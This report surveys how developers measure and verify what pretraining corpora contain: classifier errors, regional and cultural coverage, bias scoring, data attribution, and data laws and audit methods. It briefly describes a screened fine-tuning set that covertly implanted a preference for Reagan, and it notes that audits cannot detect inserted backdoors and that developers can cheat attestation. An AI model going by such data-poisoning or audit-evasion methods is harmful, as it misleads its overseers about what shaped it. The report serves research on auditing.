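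A second stage helps more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Caswell and colleagues searched the web for text in hundreds of languages, using a classifier that recognises short sequences of letters. Half of what it labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "essay" contains letter sequences common in Oromo. Another classifier based on letter sequences might well repeat this error, but a list of Oromo words would catch it. With word lists and a stronger classifier, Caswell and colleagues raised the median share of correct text per language from 5.5% to 71.2%. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a large multilingual web corpus, recommends word lists for rare languages for the same reason.

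### Estimating how much there is

If the developer knows the classifier's error rates, there is a standard correction for the raw count, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the flagged share is 1.0094%, so the estimate is 0.0094% / 0.94, or 0.01%, which matches the true share. But a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If a developer measured f as 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would be about 206,000 documents, about twice the true number, and if they measured it as 1.01%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would require checking about a million documents by hand.

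*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier barely separates the two kinds of document, because r − f is then close to zero. A dialect classifier could easily have this problem.

Social media companies have a similar problem, because posts that break their rules are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to such posts. A classifier's score affects only how likely each post is to be checked, and a language model then applies the written policy to the posts in the sample. If every item counts once, as documents in a corpus would, their estimate becomes

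share = Σ (y_i / p_i) / Σ (1 / p_i),

where y_i is 1 if sampled item i is on the topic and 0 otherwise, and p_i is its probability of being drawn. Dividing by p_i prevents the suspicious items, which are more likely to enter the sample, from inflating the estimate. But the language model's own false positives still can. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to forbidden content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is wrong.

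In the corpus of 1 billion documents, a developer might have people read 10,000 of those flagged. They would find about 94 on the topic, which implies 95,000 among all the flagged documents, give or take 19,000. This is a useful estimate at a manageable cost. The documents that the classifier missed are much harder to count. A sample of 10,000 unflagged documents would probably contain none on the topic, which would be compatible with up to about 300,000 missed documents.

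To find out how many documents the classifier misses, the developer needs a separate collection of documents known to be on the topic. These documents should be real web pages, because Anthropic's experience with filters for weapons data suggests that synthetic test documents can be misleading.

A developer who wants to compare groups also has to measure the classifier's errors separately for each group. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) does this for 17.7 million posts, correcting the classifier's figures for each political camp using only human-labelled posts from that camp. A single correction for all groups could make one group's language look rarer only because the classifier detects it less reliably.

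### Regions and cultures in 31 billion documents

A corpus can contain plenty of English text but little from a particular English-speaking country. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure coverage by region and culture as well as language across all 30.9 billion web documents in the FineWeb and FineWeb2 corpora. They looked for each document's region in its web address, using clues such as the country ending ".fr" or a folder named "uk". They could assign a region to only 25.61% of documents, because many addresses contain no such clue.

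They compared samples of these labels with two other signals, the server's location and the page's declared region. The percentages cover only pages for which these signals were available.

| Confidence in the region label | Matches the server's location | Matches the declared region | All three differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21.9% | 41.4% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 19.8% | 16.1% | 19.0% |
| Low | 17.1% | 9.6% | 22.6% |
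| Weak clues only | 37.8% | 17.1% | 33.2% |

Even the high-confidence labels disagreed with each of the other signals more than half the time. A label can be right despite a mismatch, since a French company may host an Egyptian recipe site, but the check gives little reason to trust the labels. Agreement with declared regions also isn't fully independent evidence, because page language tags were also used to build the labelling system. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against using the labels to infer where authors live or what culture they belong to.

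To label culture, they divided the corpus into locales, each a language in a region, such as Arabic in Egypt. They grouped up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 locales into topics, then mapped the topics to 14 cultural categories, including knowledge, dialects, and norms and morals. They also labelled 277 cultural benchmarks by hand with the same categories, which makes it possible to look for subjects that appear in the training data but in no benchmark, or in a benchmark but not in the training data.

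A category counted as covered in a region if it had at least 50 documents. By this standard, the corpus covered all 266 combinations of category and region, but 56 of them (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one for 11 of the 14 categories and Central America for 10. At the finer level of locales, 7.7% of combinations had neither enough documents nor a benchmark. Chichewa in Malawi had neither in any category, but it had only 546 documents in total, an average of 39 per category, so it could not have reached 50 in all of them. British English had 1.33 billion documents but no benchmark for 8 of the 14 categories.

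The cultural labels are too unreliable to give the finer results much support. When two people assigned 100 topics to categories, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled on a shared answer for 85 topics, and the automatic label matched it for just 22.4% of these. Al Ghussin and colleagues then kept each label with a probability of 22.4%, replaced the rest at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. All 266 regional combinations remained covered every time. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that the result hardly depends on what the documents are about and mostly shows that every region has a lot of them.

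The locale figures depend more on how topics are assigned to categories. The 7.7% comes from dividing each topic among several categories, and it rises to 37.6% if each topic is assigned to only one.

An earlier version of the study showed the entire Caribbean as a blind spot for both documents and benchmarks. This happened because the researchers' sampling had cut the English part of the corpus about fiftyfold while keeping the other languages whole. The full corpus contains 66.5 million English documents from the Caribbean, compared with 1.4 million in the sample. The region's main non-English languages supply only 5% of its documents, so the Caribbean total can be high even if coverage in French or Haitian Creole is poor.

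Many locales also lacked variety. In 34% of them, more than half the documents came from a single website, and 83 locales had only one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated text. A person reading 50 pages from such a locale would soon notice this. Reading documents is also important for assessing dialect coverage, as Deas and colleagues' annotators found when they checked documents a classifier had labelled as African American Language.

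### How a corpus describes people

Even a large and varied body of text about a group may be mostly hostile. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures this in two stages. The system first searches for 97 words for groups of people, covering race, nationality, religion, disability and six other categories. A classifier then checks whether each word refers to people, so that it keeps "Asian visitors" and discards "Asian cuisine". This prevents many false matches, such as "blind" in "blind date". The classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

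Another classifier labels the regard each remaining sentence shows for the group as positive, neutral or negative. This classifier did well on a test set, but language models had labelled that set, so it may share their biases.

Udagawa and colleagues combine the two results into a score for each word w, group a and type of regard r:

score = min( p(w | a) / average over groups, p(r | w, a) / average over types of regard )

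The first ratio is high if the word is unusually common in sentences about the group, and the second is high if the sentences containing the word usually show that type of regard. Suppose "terrorist" is eight times as common in sentences about Arabs as in those about the average group, and 90% of the sentences containing it show negative regard. The first ratio is 8 and the second is 0.9 divided by 1/3, or 2.7. The score for negative regard is the lower of the two, 2.7. Requiring both ratios to be high excludes words like "Lebanon", which often appear near "Arab" but imply no judgement.

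In a sample of more than 3 million English web documents, sentences that named white people were negative more often than those that named any other racial group, at over 20%. This probably reflects when writers mention that someone is white. Journalists may leave it out of a report about a new head teacher but include it in one about a racist attack. The measure covers only sentences that name the group, so it doesn't show how the corpus portrays most white people.

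Udagawa and colleagues then removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The word "terrorist" became less than half as common in sentences about Arabs, while "generosity" became slightly more common. They did not train a model on the filtered corpus, so the effect on model behaviour is unknown. The method could also remove useful text. The words most associated with negative regard for Black people include "fatally", "shot" and "cops", which suggests that many of the negative sentences report police violence. Deleting most of them would make the corpus less accurate about what has happened to Black people, even though its tone would be kinder.

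### From documents to behaviour

A developer still needs to know which documents affect the model. Counting can't settle this, as Gu and colleagues showed when their models saw biographies thousands of times and learned almost nothing from them. Data attribution estimates how much particular training data contributed to a given behaviour. A common method calculates the influence of a document x on the probability that a model completes a prompt u with the text c:

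influence = −∇log P(c | u)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The first gradient, ∇log P(c | u), is the change in the model's parameters that would make the completion more likely. The second, ∇L(x), is the change that would make the model worse at predicting the document, so the minus sign turns it into the change that learning from the document would cause. The matrix H corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. A document has a positive influence on an insult if learning from the document moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the insult more likely.

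*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports poor results from trying to make a model less toxic by deleting the documents with the most influence on toxic completions. The model had 160 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens. Removing up to 10% of the documents and retraining cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text by 21%.

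Documents often scored high because of common words such as "the". Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, and selected about 2% of tokens, mainly from documents where high scores clustered. They then trained new models to give these tokens a lower probability. Scores on two measures of overt toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to about a billion parameters.

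This is a large improvement, but working with tokens may explain only part of it, because the method also trains the model against the selected text, whereas deletion leaves text out. The gain was smaller for subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, at 2.2 to 2.4 times for a model with a billion parameters. The method also made models less fluent, especially a version of Llama 3.2, whose perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0.

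A much simpler method, filtering out documents that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.25, also beat attribution by document. It reduced the small model's toxicity by 39%, though the same classifier scored the results, which favours the filter.

### What attribution can and can't establish

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) uses the toxicity experiment to argue for using attribution more broadly. A ranking of documents is useful only for the corpus and model that produced it. If developers could work out why the top documents matter, they could look for the same property in new data without repeating the compute-intensive calculation. Finding the reason requires several kinds of evidence, which the paper divides into five questions.

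| Question | Evidence needed | What it still doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | That the same data will be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the data and comparing rival explanations, such as content and wording | That the model really depends on the suggested property |
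| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions tested on evidence not used to form them | That changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also checks for side effects | That the explanation was right, or that the change works elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's internal workings? | A separately tested account linking data, internal activity and behaviour | Which data would be best to use next |

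Suppose attribution suggests that a model gives good first-aid advice because of 5,000 pages from nursing colleges. A developer still wouldn't know what kind of pages to add, because the advice might depend on the medical content, the step-by-step format or the calm tone. The model may also have learned all it can from such pages, in which case adding more would do nothing.

Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that the toxicity experiment leaves important gaps. Coalson and colleagues reused the same selected tokens from the same corpus when they trained larger models, so they did not show that the property they found carries over to new text. They also did not show that attribution beats a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute used for attribution is counted. They report that scoring a billion tokens took 7.5 hours on one high-end processor, even with a small model. At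 that rate, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 44,000 hours, or roughly 4% of the processor time used to train the larger Olmo 3 model.

Matlin and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but they describe a test that could prove them wrong. Developers would use attribution to find a rule for choosing data, then compare it on a new corpus with simpler methods, such as choosing text by perplexity or with a quality classifier. Both approaches would get the same total computation, including the computation used for attribution. If the rules found through attribution don't perform better, the position fails. This is a fair test, and the simpler methods may well be good enough for many familiar topics.

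### Effects that no label would predict

Any method that measures coverage by content can miss data that changes how a model behaves on a topic. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 8,747 examples that people and language models had screened to remove any apparent connection with Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming Reagan as the model's favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword search nor a language model acting as judge detected anything unusual in the data, and even a perfect count of documents about Reagan would have been zero.

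Wang and colleagues tried to forecast such effects without training. They averaged the model's internal activity over the training examples, added this average to its activity while it answered test questions, and checked whether the answers changed. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. For pandas, the method predicted a rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and fine-tuning produced 30.0%. For Reagan, it predicted only 22.0%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.4%. They tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, but a developer could not reliably choose the best strength without knowing the outcome.

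Such a forecast might still help a developer decide which datasets to examine first. Researchers have tried it only on fine-tuning data made up entirely of the suspect examples, whereas a pretraining corpus would mix them with billions of ordinary documents.

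## Who can require coverage, and how could anyone check it?

A developer who has measured a corpus accurately may still have no reason to fix its gaps or tell anyone about them. The EU, China and California now have laws or standards for training data. None of those in force in December 2026 sets a minimum amount of text for any group, and only the Chinese standard sets a numerical limit on unwanted material in a corpus. Compliance is also hard to check, because an outsider has to find out both what a dataset contains and whether the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

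### What the rules demand

Rules can demand that certain data be present, that it be absent, or only that developers disclose what they used.

| Rule | Demand | Who checks | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Presence | Mostly the developer; national authorities can inspect | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU summary of training content | Disclosure | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
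| EU Code of Practice | Absence, as one option | European Commission | None for declining to sign | In force, voluntary |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Mostly absence | Developer, outside evaluators, regulators | None of its own | In force, recommended |
| California, AB 2013 | Disclosure | No agency named | None specified | In force |

Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring coverage of groups. It applies to AI systems classed as high-risk, such as software for sorting job applications. Their training data must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. The article gives no percentages, so developers have to decide what counts as representative, and the answer can vary greatly depending on whether they compare the data with the population, the system's users or something else. The article doesn't cover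 general-purpose chatbots as such. If a company builds hiring software on another company's language model, it is unclear how far the duty extends to that model's pretraining data.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These include systems used in employment, education and migration. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Once the duties apply, most developers will assess their own compliance, but national authorities will be able to demand access to the training data.

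Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The EU AI Office (2025) describes this summary as comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights without developers revealing trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". Developers describe their main sources, give the amount of data in broad ranges, and explain in general terms how they removed illegal content. They don't have to state the share of each topic or dialect, so a reader could not tell whether a corpus contains 5 million or 50 million tokens of Maltese.

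The EU also has a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Code is voluntary, while the training data summary is mandatory. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models and lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure, but developers who sign can choose other measures instead.

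California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system offered in the state. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts 12 categories of required information, none of which specifically covers how much of the data concerns a particular group or dangerous topic. The law specifies no penalty or enforcement procedure, and Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that even "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" might satisfy it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published their summaries by the deadline, though Mondaq reports that the level of detail varied.

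### China's 5% limit

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, has much more specific rules, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer must not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must check again and discard the source if it exceeds the same limit.

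The limit dates from an October 2023 draft that required developers to blacklist any source above 5%, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The draft became TC260-003, a technical document that Chinese standards officials published in February 2024 and later developed into the national standard. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* shows that the earlier text already defined a "sampling qualified rate", the percentage of sampled items with none of 31 listed risks.

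In the 2025 standard, 29 of the 31 risks count towards the 5% limit. They include obscenity, discrimination by gender, age or health, and violations of privacy. They also include incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image, so a news site that criticises the government could fail the same test as a forum full of slurs.

Developers must also filter the data they collect. An evaluator then manually reviews at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Automatic tools check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. The recommended check of the 5% rule relies more on trusting the developer, because the evaluator starts from a sample of the developer's own records.

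A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate how often something common occurs. If 4% of a text corpus breaks the rules, the sample will usually give a figure between 3.4% and 4.6%. But the pass mark allows 160 bad items in the sample, equivalent to 40 million documents in a corpus of 1 billion. Suppose that corpus contains 100,000 documents about making pathogens. The sample would contain 0.4 of them on average, and two times in three it would contain none. A developer who left in all 100,000 could pass as easily as one who had removed them.

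The limit could also reduce coverage of small groups. If a language has only ten large websites and comments on three of them push the total above 5%, a developer loses all the text on those three sites, even though most of it is harmless. The standard calls for several sources in each language, but two would be enough, and it sets no minimum amount of text.

Its clearest requirement concerning groups is that developers must test the finished model on ordinary questions it should answer, including questions about ethnicity, gender, age and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them. This discourages developers from making a model safe by having it avoid discussing a whole group, but it doesn't test whether the model's answers treat the group fairly.

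Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But the standard is designed to support the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion, so a developer who ignored it might have trouble registering such a service. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

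### Letting an auditor read the data

The simplest way to verify a claim about a corpus is to let an auditor examine the corpus. This takes little work when the claim is that certain data is present. If 5% of the records come from a group, a random sample of 4,000 will usually give an estimate between 4.3% and 5.7%, provided the auditor can recognise the group's records.

Sampling is a poor way to check that a topic is absent from a corpus, because a sample of 4,000 documents would often include none about pathogens even if the corpus contained 100,000 of them. The auditor would have to search the whole corpus with a classifier, which can produce far more false positives than there are documents on the topic.

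Neither method helps if the developer shows the auditor the wrong corpus. A developer who had trained on a million stolen medical records could leave them out of the copy it gives the auditor. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that the model was trained on the corpus it was shown.

### Proving which data produced a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose "proof of training data" as a way to provide this evidence. The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code, and checkpoints of the model saved during training. In principle, the auditor could repeat the whole run and compare the results. But a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined, so Choi and colleagues look for checks that need less computation.

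The first check prevents a developer from inventing a false history that leads to the real model. Before training, the developer computes a hash of each document, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the document changes. The hashes are then combined into a single number:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ r)

Here d_1 to d_a are the documents, H is the hash function, ∘ joins its inputs, and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The number s determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. If the developer later swaps one document for another, s changes, and the new order no longer matches the saved checkpoints. The developer also can't design a document to push the model in a chosen direction at a particular point in training, because the order isn't known until all the documents are fixed.

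The second check uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

Suppose the loss on held-out text is 3.0, and the loss on a document is 2.9 before the model trains on it and 2.6 afterwards. Memorisation, the held-out loss minus the document's loss, then rises from 0.1 to 0.4. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, average memorisation of a batch of data was highest at the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on that batch. An auditor can therefore test whether the developer used the listed data at the stated time. Checking 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

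Memorisation tests can show that a developer left out data it listed, but they cannot detect unlisted data, because the auditor has no copy to test. Choi and colleagues added unlisted data to one of the 18 segments of a GPT-2 training run. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the model's parameters had moved further than expected in that segment, and retraining the segment on the listed data gave a noticeably different result.

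Retraining takes far more than 1.3% of the original run's compute. If a developer added secret data to 9 of 18 segments, an auditor who retrained three at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one of the altered segments, but only a 17% chance if the developer had altered just one. Retraining three segments, a sixth of the run, would take about eight days on a thousand processors for the larger Olmo 3 model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would not catch a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't detect inserted backdoors. The checks also don't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data includes the model's own answers, which nobody can list beforehand.

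The method could therefore support a claim that a model was trained mostly on a stated mixture of sources, such as 10% code and 2% medical papers, but it could not show that the developer left out every protocol for growing a virus.

### One claim, step by step

An auditor who reads the corpus to check one claim learns far more than whether that claim is true. Attestation is meant to prove a single fact about the data while keeping the data secret. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) developed it for claims about the make-up of a dataset. For a dataset of 1,000 records, attesting the claim "at least 5% of the records come from group G" would mean proving that at least 50 records do.

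The developer first has to commit to a dataset, so that it can't be swapped later. Each record has a label, 1 if it comes from group G and 0 otherwise. In Duddu and colleagues' method, the developer splits every number in the dataset into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two independent servers. Neither share reveals anything by itself. For example, if sums wrap around to 0 at 10,000, a label of 1 could be split into 3,700 and 6,301, which add up to 10,001 and so wrap around to 1.

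To count the labelled records, each server adds up its shares of the labels. If the first gets 8,100 and the second 1,952, the total is 10,052, which becomes 52 because totals restart from 0 at 10,000. So 52 of the 1,000 records, or 5.2%, carry the label, and the claim holds. In the real protocol, the servers also jointly compare the count with the threshold, without revealing the count.

The servers then train a model on the same shares, again without seeing the records. The verifier, who might be a regulator or a customer, checks that this model gives the same answers as the developer's. Without this step, the developer could pass the counting check with one dataset and train its model on another.

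The result is strong evidence about the labelled records, but a dishonest developer could still do several things:

- *Label records falsely.* The servers count labels and have no way to know who wrote a text. If fewer than a third of the labelled records are genuine, as Deas and colleagues found for confident matches in a dialect, the true share is below 2%.
- *Choose worthless records.* All 52 could be copies of the same joke about the group.
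- *Use short records.* If the group's records are a tenth as long as the others, they make up only about 0.5% of the text.
- *Train the model again.* The proof covers one version of the model, and the developer could sell another.

A developer could also show the model the group's records once and all the other records four times, which would lower the group's share of training to about 1.4%. This trick would fail in Duddu and colleagues' system, where the servers run the training, unless the verifier had agreed to such settings. The trick would work against any attestation that covers the dataset but not how the developer used it.

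The developer must not control either server. Duddu and colleagues prove that a developer who held one share of the final answer could change the answer from "no" to "yes" by flipping that share. The two servers must also not exchange information, since together they could reconstruct the whole dataset.

Checking the share by counting is easy, but training this way is extremely slow. For small networks that classified X-rays or census records, the check required about 0.01 gigabytes of communication between the servers, while training required 229 to 1,438 gigabytes and took 18 to 35 minutes. The census network had only 56 artificial neurons in its hidden layers, so nobody could train a large language model this way.

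### Proofs for larger models

Researchers have since tried to make attestation practical at larger scale. One approach runs the count and the training on processors with a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor then signs a statement of what it did. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system with commercially available Intel and Nvidia hardware.

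A training corpus is often too big for protected memory, so a developer could alter records on the disk after the system had checked them. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. It multiplies the hashes together, so the product doesn't depend on the order of reading, and it includes each record's position so that the developer can't secretly rearrange the data. Signed statements can cover the distribution of some property across a dataset, the training run that used the dataset, and later fine-tuning. A verifier can link these statements into a chain.

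The extra computing time is modest. Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a collection of novels took 425 minutes with the hashing and 401 without it. Computing the distribution of a property across the collection took 577 minutes instead of 332, but a developer needs to do this only once for each dataset. When the data fitted into protected memory, the extra time was negligible in both cases.

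Frontier training is much harder to attest because it uses thousands of processors. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could prove its own part, but they leave open how to handle machines that don't follow the protocol. Verifiers must also trust Intel and Nvidia. The system doesn't guarantee protection against physical tampering or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This matters because the developer being checked may own the building that houses the machines. Like Duddu and colleagues' servers, the hardware can certify only that a program counted labels correctly.

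Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving a run as long as Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run (18,000 steps) would take about six months.

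Some researchers avoid this burden by proving less. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to tie a model's answers to an authorised dataset without proving every step of training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) focuses on fine-tuning, which is usually far shorter than pretraining, and links the proof to the data's origin and a policy for its use. Such a proof might be enough for a hospital that wants to know whether a supplier adapted a model on approved records, but it would reveal little about the pretraining corpus.

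### Working backwards from the finished model

A verifier who can't check the training data might try to infer its makeup from the model. Duddu and colleagues trained 1,000 small models on datasets with known shares of a group, then trained a classifier to estimate the share from a model's first-layer parameters. The table shows how often this classifier accepted honest developers' claims about census data when it was set to accept 5% of false claims. In the middle three rows, any share within 10 points of the claim counted as correct.

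| Claimed share | Claims about women | Claims about white people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 49% | 21% |
| 50% | 13% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The method could tell whether a group was absent or made up the whole dataset, but it rejected most honest claims in between. Our example claim of at least 5% falls between 0% and 10%, a range within which the classifier was not designed to distinguish shares. The method did better on some claims about X-rays, accepting 99% of honest ones when the share of girls and women was 30%.

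Developers could also cheat by slightly altering the model's first layer. The original classifier accepted every altered model for all the claims about one dataset and most of the claims about another. Training the classifier on altered models largely solved the problem for those two datasets, but the retrained classifier still accepted up to 35% of altered models for some claims about census data.

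Duddu and colleagues suggest using this test first and falling back on cryptography when a developer appeals against a rejection. That makes sense when rejections are rare, but for a 10% share of women, about half of honest developers would need the more demanding cryptographic procedure. Their networks were also tiny, and the approach may not work on a language model, whose corpus contains thousands of overlapping groups and topics.

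Liang and colleagues propose testing what the model can do, without trying to reconstruct its data. The developer first commits to a model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameters. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the developer can't train the model on them. The developer runs the model and proves that the reported result is correct, without revealing the parameters. One possible measure is the gap in loss between two sets of text:

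v = L(θ; S_0) − L(θ; S_1)

Suppose S_0 is writing in a minority dialect and S_1 is similar writing in standard English. If a model's loss is 2.8 on S_0 and 2.3 on S_1, the gap is 0.5, and a regulator that allows at most 0.3 would reject the model. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations and texts of 512 tokens. Proving time doesn't grow with the length of training.

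For a group that wants a model to understand its dialect, measuring the model's loss on new letters and news reports in that dialect is probably more useful than an attested share of the corpus. A developer could fill a 5% share with low-quality text, whereas a low loss on new text is harder to fake. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model gives good advice, and the auditor would need a suitable collection of texts that the developer had never seen.

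Testing is less convincing for dangerous knowledge. A model may fail an auditor's questions about pathogens because it lacks the knowledge, or because post-training taught it to refuse. Fine-tuning could quickly undo the refusals, so the auditor also has reason to ask what was in the corpus.

### Governing data before training

All these methods depend on a developer who submits a model for checking. Policy researchers have therefore looked for ways to control data earlier. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, by Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), reviews 16 possible policies and recommends five that had received little attention:

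- Data producers would insert canary tokens, unique strings that help to show whether someone later trained a model on the data without permission.
- Developers would filter malicious content out of pretraining and post-training data.
- Developers and data vendors would have to report on their datasets.
- Companies would protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, against theft.
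- Data vendors would have to check who their customers are, as banks do.

The last two fit narrow dangerous topics better than general web text. A company that sells detailed laboratory records has few customers and could reasonably ask what they plan to do with the data, but nobody can do the same for billions of public web pages. Canary tokens could help a laboratory find out that its records had leaked into a corpus, but a careful thief would look for the strings and delete them. Mandatory reporting would give auditors something to check, but false reports would be hard to detect unless regulators also had the power to inspect.

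Synthetic data could weaken all of these controls, because a developer who can generate dangerous material with another model doesn't need to buy or steal it. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that synthetic data may undermine existing governance of data and computing power, and could help malicious actors.

Data is also easy to copy and hide, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, while the computing power needed for frontier training can be detected and measured. Monitoring large data centres could reveal an undeclared training run, but not the data it used. The paper therefore argues for combining checks on computing power with checks on data. A regulator could use records of computing power to find training runs, then demand evidence about the data used in each. This would work less well for dangerous fine-tuning,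 which may need only a few processors.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Developers' most common objection is that their data is a trade secret. xAI sued to block AB 2013 shortly before it took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property and the First by compelling speech. Sokhansanj (2026) considers the law modest but the case important, because others could reuse the arguments (*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (AI Law Wiki's *News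 xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026*).

The objection has some force against publishing an exact recipe, which would help competitors, but it is weaker against a confidential inspection or a proof that reveals one number. Choi and colleagues' method requires the auditor to see the data, parameters and code, but they suggest doing this on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Developers may still refuse unless the law requires them to cooperate. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would license data and check how developers used it, but predicts that commercial concerns would make developers reluctant to hand over training records.

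Privacy is a harder problem, because proving that a corpus covers a group usually means labelling people by race, religion, health or sexuality. EU law restricts the use of such data. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows such data to be used to address bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. Attestation keeps records hidden from the verifier, but someone still has to create the labels. Inference from a finished model carries a related risk, because outsiders could use the same techniques to learn about a confidential dataset.

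Verification costs affect small developers most. A large company can afford to hash its corpus, store checkpoints and repeat part of a training run, but a university training one model for a minority language might not be able to. Applying the same rules to both could discourage projects that improve coverage. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring only a sample inspection for claims about demographic coverage, and requiring proof of training data only for the largest models or those trained on specialised biological data.
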